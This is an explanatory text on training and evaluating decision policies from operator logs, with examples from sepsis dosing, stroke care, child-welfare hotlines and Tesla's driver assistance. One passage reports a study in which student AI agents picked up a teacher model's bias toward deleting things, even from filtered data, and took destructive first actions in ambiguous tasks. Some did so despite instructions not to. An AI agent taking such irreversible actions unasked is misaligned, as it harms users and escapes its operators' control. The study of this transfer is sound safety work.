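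Goldberg's result also depends on the model being too simple to copy everything. A modern neural network can also learn the lapses if something in the log, such as the last hour of a night shift, predicts them.

### Copying only some operators or cases

If some operators follow an outside standard and others break it, developers can train only on those who follow it. Choosing operators by their outcomes is riskier. If 50 equally skilled doctors each treat 100 similar patients, and each patient has a 10% chance of a complication, the doctor with the best record will typically have about four complications instead of 10, by luck alone. A model trained on that doctor's cases would copy habits that had nothing to do with the result, and learn from only a fiftieth of the data. In a real hospital, doctors who see easier patients would also have better records.

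Developers can choose training data by case instead of by person. In *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021), De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues propose learning from experts where they agree and from recorded outcomes everywhere else. They first train a model to predict what an expert would decide, then pick out the cases where it predicts one decision with high confidence, for example above 95%.

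High confidence can reflect one person's habit, though, if a single doctor handles nearly all cases of a certain kind. The researchers calculate how much each prediction would change if one expert's decisions counted slightly more, and discard cases where the confidence depends on one or a few people. The final model learns from the experts' decisions in the remaining cases.

De-Arteaga and colleagues tested the method on calls to a child maltreatment hotline. A model trained to predict whether a child would later go into care missed some cases that call workers treated as high-risk, and the new method was significantly more precise on these cases. Experts may agree only because they share a bias, so the researchers suggest checking whether the agreed decisions fall unevenly on different demographic groups. This check can point to a shared bias but can't prove one.

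### Removing, reweighting and correcting examples

Another option is to keep all the operators but remove the rows that show an unsafe habit. Suppose dispatchers did 1,000 switching jobs on busy shifts and 1,000 on quiet ones, and took a shortcut in 70% of the busy jobs and 10% of the quiet ones. Removing the shortcuts leaves 300 busy jobs and 900 quiet ones. A model trained on these learns the safe procedure, but three-quarters of its examples come from quiet shifts, when the procedure is easiest to follow.

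Developers can restore the balance by counting each remaining busy job 3.3 times and each remaining quiet job 1.1 times. This works only if the 300 remaining busy jobs resemble the 700 they removed. If dispatchers followed the procedure on busy shifts only when a job was simple, and nobody recorded which jobs were simple, this weighting can't correct for the hidden confounder.

Correcting a row avoids the problem because it preserves the mix of cases. Developers keep the situation and replace the recorded action with the one the standard requires. Someone qualified has to decide what the operator should have done. The recorded outcome still came from the original action, so a corrected row can train a model to copy decisions but would mislead one that learns from outcomes.

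All these methods assume that a model can't learn a habit from data in which the habit never appears. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) tested this assumption on AI agents, models that carry out tasks using software tools. Distillation means training one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher.

The researchers first trained a teacher on 150 tasks where the right answer was to delete something, such as the account of a spam bot. The teacher then wrote 400 short plans for tasks that gave no reason to delete anything, such as listing files. The researchers discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or matched any of 25 patterns for words such as "remove", "wipe" and "clean". In three runs, this left between 64 and 245 of the 400 plans. The researchers trained students on the remaining plans, then gave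 the students 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, where they could delete something or take a milder step such as archiving it.

The students chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of trials, compared with 1.2% for the same model without the extra training. Two control groups tested how much of this difference came from the teacher's bias. One had a teacher trained on random harmless tasks. The other, the format-matched control, had a teacher trained on the original 150 tasks with every destructive action replaced by a reversible one. In a second test, the models could investigate before acting, and the software carried out their commands.

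| Model | Destructive first choice, written plan | Runs that ended with something destroyed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No extra training | 1.2% | 6.4% |
| Student of the biased teacher | 35.5% | 33.9% |
| Student of the format-matched teacher | 6.9% | 11.2% |
| Student of the teacher trained on random tasks | 16.4% | 5.4% |

Some of the increase in written plans came from training on short plans of any kind, which taught students to commit to one action immediately, so the gap between the biased and format-matched students is a better measure of the inherited habit. That gap was about 29 percentage points for written plans and 23 for runs that ended in destruction. The effect's size is very uncertain because the three training runs gave rates of 8.8%, 37.8% and 59.8% for written plans.

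A stricter filter didn't help. The researchers had another language model check the filtered plans, and it found one destructive command that the word filter had missed. After they removed that command and retrained the students, the average rate was 41.8%.

Dang and colleagues could not establish how the habit passed to the students. One possibility is that the filter helped transmit it. The filter removed 39% to 84% of the biased teacher's plans but almost none of the control teachers', so which tasks remained may have carried information even though each remaining plan was harmless. With larger models, however, the filter kept most of the plans, and the students still acquired the habit. Another possibility is that training on a teacher's output makes the student's parameters more like the teacher's, which could transfer other behaviour too.

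The teachers in this study were models, so we can only infer that the same thing could happen with human logs. Human operators share no parameters with a model, so the second explanation can't apply to them. Even between models, the increase was 9.3 points instead of 34.3 when the teacher and student came from different model families. A filter could still leave a trace in a human log, as the switching example shows. Developers who filter a log should therefore test the finished model in ambiguous situations where the habit could appear, rather than treat clean data as proof that the habit is gone.

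### Choosing which outcome to optimise

Training on outcomes can avoid directly copying operators' decisions, but developers must then choose an outcome, and a convenient one may not measure what they intend. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examines software that American health systems used to select patients with complex needs for extra care. The software predicted each patient's future healthcare costs, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more.

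In the US, Black patients often incur considerably lower costs than white patients with similar needs. De-Arteaga and colleagues explain that an algorithm trained on cost may therefore rank healthier white patients above sicker Black patients. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

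They also trained new models on the same patients, changing only the target. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. Past spending partly reflects who received care, so the software's apparently objective score of medical need also reflected unequal access to care.

The child maltreatment hotline has a similar problem. A child can be at risk and benefit from a social worker's visit without needing to leave the family. A model trained to predict placement in care would rate many such children as low-risk, and a hotline that relied on it could fail to send a social worker to them.

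### Why offline reinforcement learning stays close to past practice

Even with a well-chosen outcome, the logs contain little information about actions that operators seldom took. Suppose 25 possible doses are equally good. Estimates for common doses will be close to the truth, while estimates for rare doses, each based on a few patients, will be scattered widely above and below it. A program that picks the dose with the highest estimate will usually pick a rare one whose value it has overestimated.

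Conservative methods of offline reinforcement learning counter this by lowering the estimated value of actions that are rare in the log. A simplified version is

$$\tilde{Q}(s,a) = \hat{Q}(s,a) - \frac{\alpha}{\pi_b(a \mid s)},$$

where $\hat{Q}(s,a)$ is the estimated total reward after taking action $a$ in situation $s$, $\pi_b(a \mid s)$ is how often operators took that action in that situation, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty.

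Suppose survival scores 1, death scores −1, and $\alpha$ is 0.01. A shortcut that 70% of operators take then loses 0.014, a slower procedure that 29% follow loses 0.034, and a new technique that 1% use loses 1. The program would choose the new technique over the shortcut only if it saved about 50 more patients in every 100.

The penalty depends only on how rare an action is. It applies equally to a reckless dose and a new treatment that clinical trials support, and barely affects an unsafe habit that most operators share. Weakening the penalty gives the program more freedom to improve on past practice, but also to act on estimates that the log can't support. Other methods restrict the policy to actions similar to those in the log, or learn values only from logged actions, and have much the same trade-off.

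### Combining imitation and value when the model is used

Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, made this trade-off when the model is used rather than when it is trained. They trained a language model to imitate clinicians' choices among 25 combinations of vasopressor and fluid doses. A separate value model learned from patients' survival. Every four hours, the system draws eight suggestions from the language model and removes those on which the value model's two internal estimates disagree strongly, unless that would leave none. It then recommends the remaining suggestion that the value model rates highest.

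The number of suggestions controls how far the system can depart from past practice. Leaving the filter aside, if the imitator gives the value model's favourite action a probability $p$, the chance that the system recommends it is

$$1-(1-p)^8.$$

When the value model favours an action, a 1% probability under the imitator rises to 8%, and a 30% probability rises to 94%. An action with zero probability under the imitator can never appear. The value model can therefore make a minority's good practice the usual recommendation. But if the log contains no accident and the value model so comes to favour a shortcut that 70% of clinicians take, the system will recommend that shortcut more than 99.9% of the time.

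The researchers estimated the system's performance from the records of 500 patients held out of training. They counted survival as 1 and death as −1, with a small discount for each four-hour step. The system scored 0.881 and the clinicians 0.667, a difference of 0.214 (95% interval 0.091 to 0.300). Replacing the language model with an ordinary numerical imitator gave a similar pattern, so the gain came from the selection step.

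A gain this large is hard to believe if taken literally. The records average between nine and 10 treatment steps per patient, so a policy that saved everyone would score roughly 0.92 if stays kept their length. A score of 0.881 would then mean that about 2% of patients died, whereas 15% actually did. Pei and colleagues caution that their scores don't measure changes in mortality. A version without the filter scored 1.022, although the maximum possible score is 1. With a second estimation method, the estimated gain was about 0.12.

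They also tried the imitator at a hospital in Beijing, with a value model trained on that hospital's records. The estimated gain among 571 patients was 0.058, with an interval from −0.043 to 0.172, which includes zero. The evidence supports further testing of the design but doesn't establish that it would help patients.

After the system has chosen a dose, another language model writes the justification shown to the doctor. This order prevents a persuasive explanation from influencing the choice, but the model writing the justification never receives the values that decided the dose, so doctors can't rely on it to give the system's actual reason.

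### Hard limits

A hard limit blocks an action regardless of what the model has learned, either because the software sets the action's probability to zero or because the equipment rejects the command. An instruction to the model is weaker. When Dang and colleagues told their student models not to destroy anything, the models still did in up to 3% of trials in nearly every condition, and in 14.1% in one. Removing the deletion tools would have prevented this.

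The limit has to come from a sound standard, as a Tesla recall illustrates. In October 2020, Tesla released a version of its driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving Beta, that could roll through junctions where every approach has a stop sign. According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), a car could enter at up to 5.6 mph without stopping if seven conditions held. These included that the driver had switched the feature on, the car detected no relevant traffic, cyclists or pedestrians nearby, and every road at the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

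Tesla's engineers designed this behaviour deliberately. The software hadn't learned it from drivers, although it matched many drivers' habits. The seven conditions were hard limits on when the car could do it, but the action itself appeared to break state laws requiring a complete stop. Writing rules by hand therefore doesn't keep a tolerated risk out of a system if the people who write the rules accept the risk.

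In January 2022, after two meetings with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, Tesla agreed to recall 53,822 cars and disable the feature with a software update. Tesla knew of no collisions or injuries related to it, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that "there were no safety issues". Insurance Journal reports that NHTSA pointed to a federal ban on selling cars with unsafe defects, "including intentional design choices that are unsafe". The 15 months without a known collision or injury are also weaker evidence of safety than they seem, because only a few thousand cars had the software until the end of September 2021.

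Disabling the feature did not guarantee full stops. In February 2023, Tesla recalled all 362,758 cars with the software. The regulator's examples of unsafe behaviour at junctions included failing to come to a complete stop (Fortune, 2023).

Tesla later replaced most of its hand-written driving rules with a neural network trained on human driving. InsideEVs describes a 2023 demonstration of that version in which the car slowed at a stop sign but crossed the line without stopping. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, said that only 0.5% of people in the company's data came to a full stop. A model that always copied the most likely action in such data would never stop fully. If a system instead sampled eight actions and chose a full stop whenever one appeared, it would stop fully only 4% of the time. Musk said that Tesla had trained the system to obey stop signs because regulators insisted.

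Tesla's *Article 39*, an undated submission to European regulators, describes the current network as imitating "high quality and safe driving from humans". In tests on set routes in six European cities, safety drivers had to intervene at 191 of 2,707 stop signs, the second-highest failure rate among 24 types of road feature. Tesla reports no safety-critical events in these tests and doesn't explain the failures. In some cases the car may have missed the sign, so the figures don't prove that it copied drivers' habits.

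The same submission requests permission for the car to exceed its detected speed limit to match surrounding traffic. In support, Tesla examined 680 samples of the car driving above the detected limit and found that in 98% it went no faster than the median speed of nearby vehicles. This compares the car with other drivers, whose speeding is the habit in question. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety organisation, applies a legal standard instead. Its *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026), published in September, urges EU authorities and national governments not to approve two speed-related functions of the software.

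Strictly enforcing the detected speed limit would also have a drawback, Tesla argues, because the car sometimes gets the limit wrong and would then drive much more slowly than the traffic around it. Developers who add a hard limit therefore have to check that the system can measure what the limit depends on, and decide what it should do when the measurement is uncertain.

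## Estimating from records how a learned policy would perform

Before anyone uses a new policy on patients or a live grid, its developers need some idea of how it would affect outcomes, but the log holds only the outcomes of what operators did. Off-policy evaluation tries to estimate the new policy's outcomes statistically from that log, and its results depend heavily on how far the policy departs from past practice.

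### Why agreement with operators proves little

The simplest score is the share of decisions in which the model and the operator agree. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) reports that a sepsis model matched clinicians in 67.6% of decisions about fluids and 90.5% of decisions about vasopressors. These rates show that clinicians would find most of the advice familiar, but not that it is safe. Suppose clinicians wrongly withhold a drug in 5% of cases. A model that copies every decision, including the mistakes, scores 100%, while one that corrects only the mistakes scores 95%. A model that keeps the mistakes and makes new ones in another 5% of cases also scores 95%.

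The sepsis study therefore also estimated outcomes, using 6,928 patients held out of training, and the model's advice had a higher estimated value than the clinicians' treatment. Such estimates can miss an inherited habit too. Ren and Liao compared two sepsis models, and the one that imitated clinicians more closely had the slightly higher estimated value (65.29 against 63.43), even though their counterfactual audit showed that it reduced treatment as lactate rose.

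### Importance sampling

Importance sampling gives more weight to past cases in which operators happened to act as the new policy would. For each decision in a case, the analyst divides the probability that the new policy $\pi$ gives to the recorded action by the probability that operators took it under the behaviour policy $\pi_b$. Multiplying these ratios over all $T$ decisions gives the weight of case $i$, and the estimate is the weighted average of the total rewards $R_i$:

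$$w_i=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})}{\pi_b(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})},\qquad \hat V=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i R_i .$$

The estimate is right on average if the probabilities are correct, there is no hidden confounder, operators sometimes took each action the policy might take, and the policy didn't learn from the same cases. But its variance can grow exponentially with the number of decisions, as Jiang and Li (2015) warn in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*.

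Suppose clinicians decided three times per patient whether to give a drug. They gave it at 10% of decisions, at random, and a new policy would give it at 90%. Each decision to give the drug multiplies the patient's weight by 0.9/0.1 = 9, and each decision to withhold it divides the weight by 9. A typical log of 1,000 patients looks like this:

| Times the patient received the drug | Patients | Weight of each | Share of all weight |
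| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 1 | 729 | 72.9% |
| 2 | 27 | 9 | 24.3% |
| 1 | 243 | 0.11 | 2.7% |
| 0 | 729 | 0.001 | 0.1% |

Just 28 patients account for 97% of the weight, and one of them accounts for 73%. If about 80% of the others survived, the estimated survival rate under the new policy is 95% if that patient lived and 22% if they died.

The effective sample size measures this concentration:

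$$\text{ESS}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}=\frac{1{,}000^2}{533{,}631}\approx 1.9 .$$

The estimate is about as reliable as an average over two patients. A higher effective sample size isn't always reassuring. A log of this size has a 37% chance of containing nobody who received the drug three times, which is how the new policy would usually treat a patient. Without the one such patient in this log, the effective sample size would rise to about 34, but the weights would average only 0.27, when they should average about 1. An auditor should ask for both the effective sample size and the average weight.

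A common variant, weighted importance sampling, divides by the sum of the weights instead of by $N$, which keeps the estimate within the possible range. If two patients had received the drug three times and both had lived, the ordinary method would estimate a survival rate of 168%, and the weighted method 97%. If no patient had received it three times, the weighted method would still estimate 81%, based mostly on people who received it twice. The weighted method's bias shrinks as the log grows, but with a small log, its estimate may look plausible and still describe a different treatment from the one being tested.

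Weights this lopsided also occur with real logs. When Pei and colleagues calculated weights for one comparison policy on 500 sepsis patients, one patient accounted for 499.9 of the total weight of 500, even with a cap on the ratio at each decision.

Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, tried several estimators on data from 19,275 intensive-care patients with sepsis, scoring survival as 100 and death as −100. Across 50 random splits of the data, the unweighted methods gave values many orders of magnitude outside that range. A weighted method gave plausible values, but they varied so widely that the researchers couldn't draw firm conclusions about how the learned policy compared with clinicians, random treatment or no treatment. Developers can test an estimator by checking whether it distinguishes ordinary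 care from no treatment. If it doesn't, its estimates for a new policy are of very little use.

### Fitted Q-evaluation

*Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (Le, Voloshin and Yue, 2019) introduced fitted Q-evaluation (FQE), which works with single steps, whereas importance sampling needs whole cases that match the new policy. Each step consists of a situation $s$, an action $a$, a reward $r$ and the next situation $s'$. FQE estimates $Q(s,a)$, the expected total reward from taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and following the new policy afterwards.

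1. Start with an arbitrary guess, $Q_0$.
2. For every step in the log, calculate a target from the recorded reward and the current guess about what follows: $y = r + \gamma\, Q_{k-1}(s', \pi(s'))$. The discount $\gamma$ is usually slightly below 1.
3. Train a model to predict $y$ from $s$ and $a$. This model is the new guess, $Q_k$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, then average $Q(s,\pi(s))$ over the patients' first situations.

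Each round carries information about the outcome one step further back in time, which lets FQE combine parts of different cases. Suppose one patient received a drug on the first day, stabilised, received it again on the second day and died. Another patient reached the same stable condition without the drug, received none on the second day and recovered. FQE can use both cases to evaluate a policy that always gives the drug on the first day and never on the second. Importance sampling gives both patients a weight of zero because neither was treated that way on both days.

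The drawback is that the model in step 3 must estimate the results of actions that operators seldom took, and step 2 feeds those estimates into the next round. Gottesman and colleagues noticed that learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all of those patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the log contained almost no patients who had received minimal treatment and whose outcomes could correct an optimistic estimate. A related method, which models how patients change and evaluates the policy inside that model, gave their learned policy a value of about 70. Saving every patient would have been worth only about 50 unless stays also became much shorter.

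FQE fits new values for a policy that is already fixed. In a direct estimate, developers instead use the values that the learning algorithm calculated while it was choosing actions, so the estimate counts any overestimates that led to those choices as gains.

### Doubly robust estimation

Doubly robust estimation starts with a model's prediction and corrects it with importance weights. For a single decision, the estimate is the average over all cases of

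$$\hat V(s)+\rho\,\bigl(r-\hat R(s,a)\bigr),$$

where $\hat V(s)$ is the reward the model predicts under the new policy, $\hat R(s,a)$ is its prediction for the action the operator took, and $\rho$ is the ratio of the two policies' probabilities for that action.

Suppose clinicians chose between treatments A and B by tossing a coin, and the new policy always chooses A. Among 100 patients, 50 received A and 40 of them survived, but the model predicts only 70% survival with A. Patients who received A have $\rho = 2$, and the others have $\rho = 0$. The model's prediction implies 35 survivors among the 50, so the correction is $2 \times (40-35)/100$, or 10 percentage points, and the final estimate is the correct 80%. If the model had predicted 80%, the correction would have been zero even with the wrong weights. The method therefore needs only one of its two parts to be right, which explains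 its name.

Jiang and Li extended the formula to a series of decisions by working backwards from the last one:

$$V_t=\hat V(s_t)+\rho_t\bigl(r_t+\gamma V_{t+1}-\hat Q(s_t,a_t)\bigr).$$

The estimate can vary widely even with a perfect model, because the same weights multiply the random variation in outcomes. *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2016) introduced a weighted version to reduce this variation, but Gottesman and colleagues found that on sepsis records it reproduced their model's optimistic bias.

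If no patient in the example had received A, every $\rho$ would be zero, and the estimate would be the model's uncorrected prediction. A hidden confounder can distort both the weights and the model. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* therefore recommends reporting several estimators but treating their agreement only as a diagnostic, since they may share a false assumption.

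### How an apparent gain in stroke care disappeared

*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, August 2026) shows how a standard evaluation can produce a statistically convincing gain that fails further checks. The study used a Korean registry of 129,033 stroke patients from 20 large hospitals. Its main analysis covered the 44,894 who arrived after a 2018 change in guidelines and had complete records. The policies chose among six combinations of drugs such as anticoagulants and statins, once in the acute phase and again at discharge. The outcome was the patient's score three months later on the modified Rankin Scale, which runs from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death).

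Rhee tested five families of algorithms, including behaviour cloning and several kinds of offline reinforcement learning, and 14 reward designs, but not every combination of the two. When all five families used the same reward, Rhee found no evidence that any of them improved on the doctors. Rhee then varied the reward for one configuration of a conservative algorithm, CQL, and estimated the gains with FQE.

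| Reward | Estimated gain over doctors | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard, based on the three-month outcome | +0.0069 | +0.0001 to +0.0140 |
| Standard plus a penalty for early deterioration | +0.0101 | +0.0058 to +0.0145 |
| The same penalty, with prognosis removed from the final outcome only | −0.0065 | −0.0111 to −0.0019 |
| Prognosis removed from both the penalty and the final outcome | +0.0025 | −0.0024 to +0.0075 |
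| One-year outcome | +0.0133 | +0.0062 to +0.0205 |
| One-year outcome with prognosis removed | −0.0004 | −0.0050 to +0.0040 |

Chance alone would very rarely produce a gain as large as +0.0101 (p = 0.0002), but the gain was small, roughly 0.06 of a point on the Rankin scale. When Rhee removed prognosis from both parts of the reward, the gain fell to +0.0025 (p = 0.291), which is compatible with no improvement.

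To remove the effect of prognosis, Rhee trained a model to predict each patient's outcome from 743 facts that excluded treatment, then based the reward only on the difference between the actual and predicted outcomes. Suppose one patient is predicted to end at 4 on the Rankin scale, where lower is better, but ends at 3, while another is predicted to end at 1 but ends at 2. A reward based on the raw outcome is higher for the second patient, who had the milder stroke, but the adjusted reward is higher for the first, who did better than expected.

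Rhee calls the problem reward-embedded confounding. Doctors treat severe strokes differently, and those strokes also have worse outcomes, so a reward based on the outcome largely reflects how ill the patient was at the start. If the evaluation doesn't fully separate the effects of illness from those of treatment, it can credit a policy for choices that are merely more common in milder strokes.

The table doesn't isolate this mechanism perfectly. In theory, subtracting a prediction based only on the patient's starting condition lowers the value of every policy equally, so the gap between a policy and the doctors shouldn't change. A change suggests that FQE had adjusted poorly for severity, or that the prediction used facts missing from the policy's 421 inputs. The standard reward also had extra terms for death and near-complete recovery, which the adjusted reward dropped. Changing the reward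 can change the policy that the algorithm learns, so some of the fall may come from these differences. Even so, a gain that depends this much on the form of the reward isn't good evidence of better care.

### Why the usual checks missed it

An E-value measures how strongly an unmeasured factor would have to be linked to both treatment and outcome to explain away an effect. Rhee calculated an E-value of 18.37 for the gain of +0.0101, which suggests that only an implausibly strong hidden confounder could explain it away. However, an E-value covers only factors missing from the log, so it does not address severity, which was in the log and had entered the evaluation through the reward.

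Rhee also calculated the E-value in an unusual way. An E-value starts from a risk ratio, which Rhee had to derive from a difference in policy value by dividing the gain by its standard error. A tiny gain can therefore have a very large E-value if the estimate appears precise. Under other assumptions about precision, the same gain had an E-value of 35.79 or 302.43.

Importance sampling couldn't reliably estimate how the policy would perform. The effective sample size was 93.6 patients, or 0.21% of the total, and the largest weight was 980 trillion. Doctors had prescribed an anticoagulant alone to 2.5% of patients, while the policy recommended it much more often for patients with an irregular heartbeat. FQE doesn't use these weights, but it also has to learn about that treatment from the few patients who received it.

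Across about 450 training runs, direct estimates of performance were 5 to 131 times as large as the FQE estimates. Because nobody knows the true values, the ratio shows how much the choice of method matters, not the exact size of the error. Rhee notes that three widely cited studies, including the one that introduced the AI Clinician, claimed improvements of 10–32% without reporting FQE.

Two analyses without reinforcement learning had similar results. One compared predicted outcomes with and without a statin, and the apparent benefit shrank by 75% after the adjustment for prognosis. The other found no significant reduction in repeat ischaemic strokes in any of three treatment comparisons.

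### The six-step checklist

Rhee turned these checks into a list for other studies.

| Step | What to check | Result in the stroke study |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. FQE | Report it, and don't rely on a direct estimate that is at least twice as large | Direct estimates were 5–131 times as large |
| 2. Effective sample size | Require at least 10% of patients before using importance sampling | 0.21%, so importance sampling failed |
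| 3. Hidden confounders | Calculate an E-value, but don't treat a high one as sufficient | 18.37, which looked reassuring |
| 4. Reward | Remove baseline prognosis and estimate the gain again | The gain was no longer significant |
| 5. Other causal methods | See whether methods without reinforcement learning agree | They found little or no benefit |
| 6. Subgroups | See whether differences between groups survive the adjustment | A difference by stroke severity did, but one between hospitals didn't |

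Step 4 is the most useful addition because developers can apply it to any log where the reward depends on how bad the situation was at the start. For example, a grid policy rewarded for avoiding power cuts may look good because it acts mostly on calm days.

The thresholds deserve less trust. Step 2 also accepts a doubly robust estimate that differs from FQE by up to 0.02, which is twice the gain that Rhee set out to test. Rhee derived the checklist from the same registry and has not validated it elsewhere. Rhee, the study's only author, works for a medical AI company. The hospitals already followed guidelines closely, which left little room for improvement.

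The data were also a weak test of sequential decision-making. Between the two decisions, 98.3% of the patient features stayed the same. Of the seven that changed, six recorded the treatment, and the seventh, stroke severity after 24 hours, was missing from about 80% of records.

Removing the effect of prognosis can also remove some real benefit, because facts that predict the outcome also predict who receives which drug. Rhee estimates this over-correction at no more than 27%, assuming the treatment helps everyone equally. When only the final outcome is adjusted, allowing for this over-correction raises the gain from 0.0033 to about 0.0045, which is still less than 3% of the smallest difference that matters to patients.

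### Which comparisons a benchmark can support

Researchers often compare policies on a benchmark, a simulated environment with fixed rules. A benchmark built from records has the same gaps as the records, and its designers have to fill them. *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?* (Alif, Mustari and Afrin, 2026) examines one such benchmark, ICU-Sepsis, which has 713 patient states and 25 possible treatments. Only 2,238 combinations of state and treatment appeared often enough in the records to estimate what happens next. The benchmark's designers had to invent the results of the other 15,587.

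By default, ICU-Sepsis gives a rare treatment the average effect of the common treatments in the same state. Its software can instead be set to treat every rare treatment as fatal. Alif and colleagues used these two rules as the ends of an interval. The death rule gives the lowest survival rate consistent with the records of common treatments. The averaging rule gives the highest, provided that rare treatments have no hidden benefit. If they might have one, the upper end is higher.

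| Policy | Survival if rare treatments kill | Survival if they work like the average | Highest survival with no assumption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best policy using only well-recorded treatments | 87.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| A standard learned policy (BCQ) without that restriction | 70.5% | 80.2% | 83.8% |
| Clinicians | 41.6% | 78.2% | 89.2% |
| Random treatment | 0.8% | 78.0% | 99.7% |

The default rule makes random treatment look as good as the clinicians' treatment, a result that reflects the rule more than the medicine. Under a safer test, one policy beats another only if its lowest value is above the other's highest. Among comparisons of learned policies in which at least one might use a rare treatment, only 6.6% passed this test without the assumption that rare treatments have no hidden benefit. With that assumption, 46.3% passed, but the figure fell to 24.9% if rare treatments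 had a tenth of the largest possible hidden benefit.

Using a sepsis simulator whose exact rules they knew, Alif and colleagues checked 152,237 comparisons that passed the test and found none wrong. When they instead estimated the common treatments' effects from simulated hospital records, as a real benchmark must, about one in ten passing comparisons was wrong. Intervals wide enough to cover this sampling error with 95% confidence spanned at least 94% of the possible range and supported no comparisons. The test therefore protects against errors from filling gaps in the log arbitrarily, but not against errors from a small log or a missing confounder.

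### What a data release has to preserve

Hospitals often simplify records before sharing them, for instance by replacing ages with age bands. This can make a policy impossible to evaluate, however many records they release. Suppose a policy gives a drug only to patients over 70, but the released data has a single band for ages 60 to 80. Half the patients in the band are over 70, and clinicians gave the drug at random. The data shows 60% survival both with and without the drug.

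Those figures would result if the drug raised survival from 30% to 90% in the older half and lowered it from 90% to 30% in the younger half. They would also result if the drug had the opposite effect in each half. The policy's survival rate would be 90% in the first case and 30% in the second, and a million more records with the same age band wouldn't show which is true.

Lee, Zou and Kosorok (2026), in *What a Data Release Must Preserve for Off-Policy Evaluation*, proved that a release supports the evaluation of a policy, whatever the outcomes turn out to be, only if it never merges situations in which the ratio $\pi(a\mid s)/\pi_b(a\mid s)$ differs for an action the policy might take. This condition is also sufficient if the original situations contain every confounder and operators sometimes took each relevant action. A release can lose much detail and still meet the condition. Sometimes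 a release supports a comparison of two policies even when it can't give the value of either.

Lee and colleagues illustrate the point with HeartSteps, a study of phone prompts to exercise. A later version of the system used a rule based on whether someone had taken fewer than 150 steps in the previous 40 minutes. When they grouped minute-by-minute step counts into five-minute bins, they could no longer tell which side of the threshold the person was on at 6.4–6.9% of 6,590 time points. With 30-minute bins, the share was 33–51%, depending on where the bins began. Adding just the 40-minute total resolved every case. Anyone preparing data for release should therefore ask which policies people want to evaluate before deciding what to merge, or run the evaluation on the original records and release only the results.

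### One number, an interval or no number

A single estimate is reasonable only when the log contains many cases like those the new policy would create. Otherwise, it can be more misleading than informative.

| What the checks show | What to report |
| --- | --- |
| Operators often took the recommended actions, the weights are well spread and average about 1, several estimators agree, and the gain survives removing prognosis | The estimate with its confidence interval, and the operators' own result for comparison |
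| The policy sometimes takes rare actions, or staff can limit the size of a suspected hidden confounder | The lowest and highest values that the evidence allows, the assumptions behind them, and how often the policy takes rare actions |
| A few cases carry most of the weight and no other method has adequate data, the policy depends on actions nobody took, the score is impossible, or a deliberately bad policy scores equally well | No number |

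A confidence interval covers only sampling error and narrows as the log grows. The interval for rare actions covers what developers can't learn from the log, so more records of the same kind may leave it just as wide. Combining the two into a single margin of error would hide which problem the developers need to solve.

Neither interval accounts for accidents too rare to appear in the log. Developers who can't justify a numerical estimate can still list the situations in which the new policy and the operators would act differently, and ask outside experts to judge each one.

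## Auditing systems trained on treatment records

The AI Clinician, a system that recommends drug doses for sepsis, is a useful case study in auditing because its developers and critics have argued about it in print since 2018. Doctors treat the low blood pressure of severe sepsis with intravenous fluids and vasopressors. They often don't know the best dose of either for a particular patient, and too much can do harm.

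### What the developers claimed

*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023) describes a system trained on the records of 17,083 intensive-care patients in Boston. Its developers divided each stay into four-hour steps and used 48 variables, such as age and vital signs, to assign each step to one of 750 patient states. The possible actions were the 25 combinations of five fluid levels and five vasopressor levels. The developers counted how often each action led from one state to another, ignoring transitions that occurred fewer than five times. They then set a reward of +100 for survival and −100 for death and calculated the best action in each state.

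They built 500 versions, chose the one with the best worst-case estimate, and tested it on 79,073 admissions to other American intensive-care units. Weighted importance sampling gave the system a value of 84.5 and the doctors 56.9. The system recommended less fluid than doctors gave, and would have had patients on vasopressors 30% of the time instead of 17%. Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched its recommendations. Imperial College London's *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients* reported that the system matched or beat the doctors' decision 98% of the time. These results all came from old records, and no doctor had yet used the system to treat anyone.

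### The objections

In *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) pointed to an odd result in the developers' own figures. A policy of never giving either drug scored better than the doctors in most of the 500 versions.

In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied for the developers. They explained that the no-drug policy scored well because importance sampling evaluates it on patients who received no drugs, and those were the healthiest patients. They argued that the AI Clinician couldn't be benefiting in the same way, since it recommended more vasopressor than doctors gave. Their explanation of the no-drug score is convincing, but it also supports the critics. When each policy is evaluated on a different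 group of patients, any policy that agrees with doctors mostly in the easier cases can score too high, whatever its average dose.

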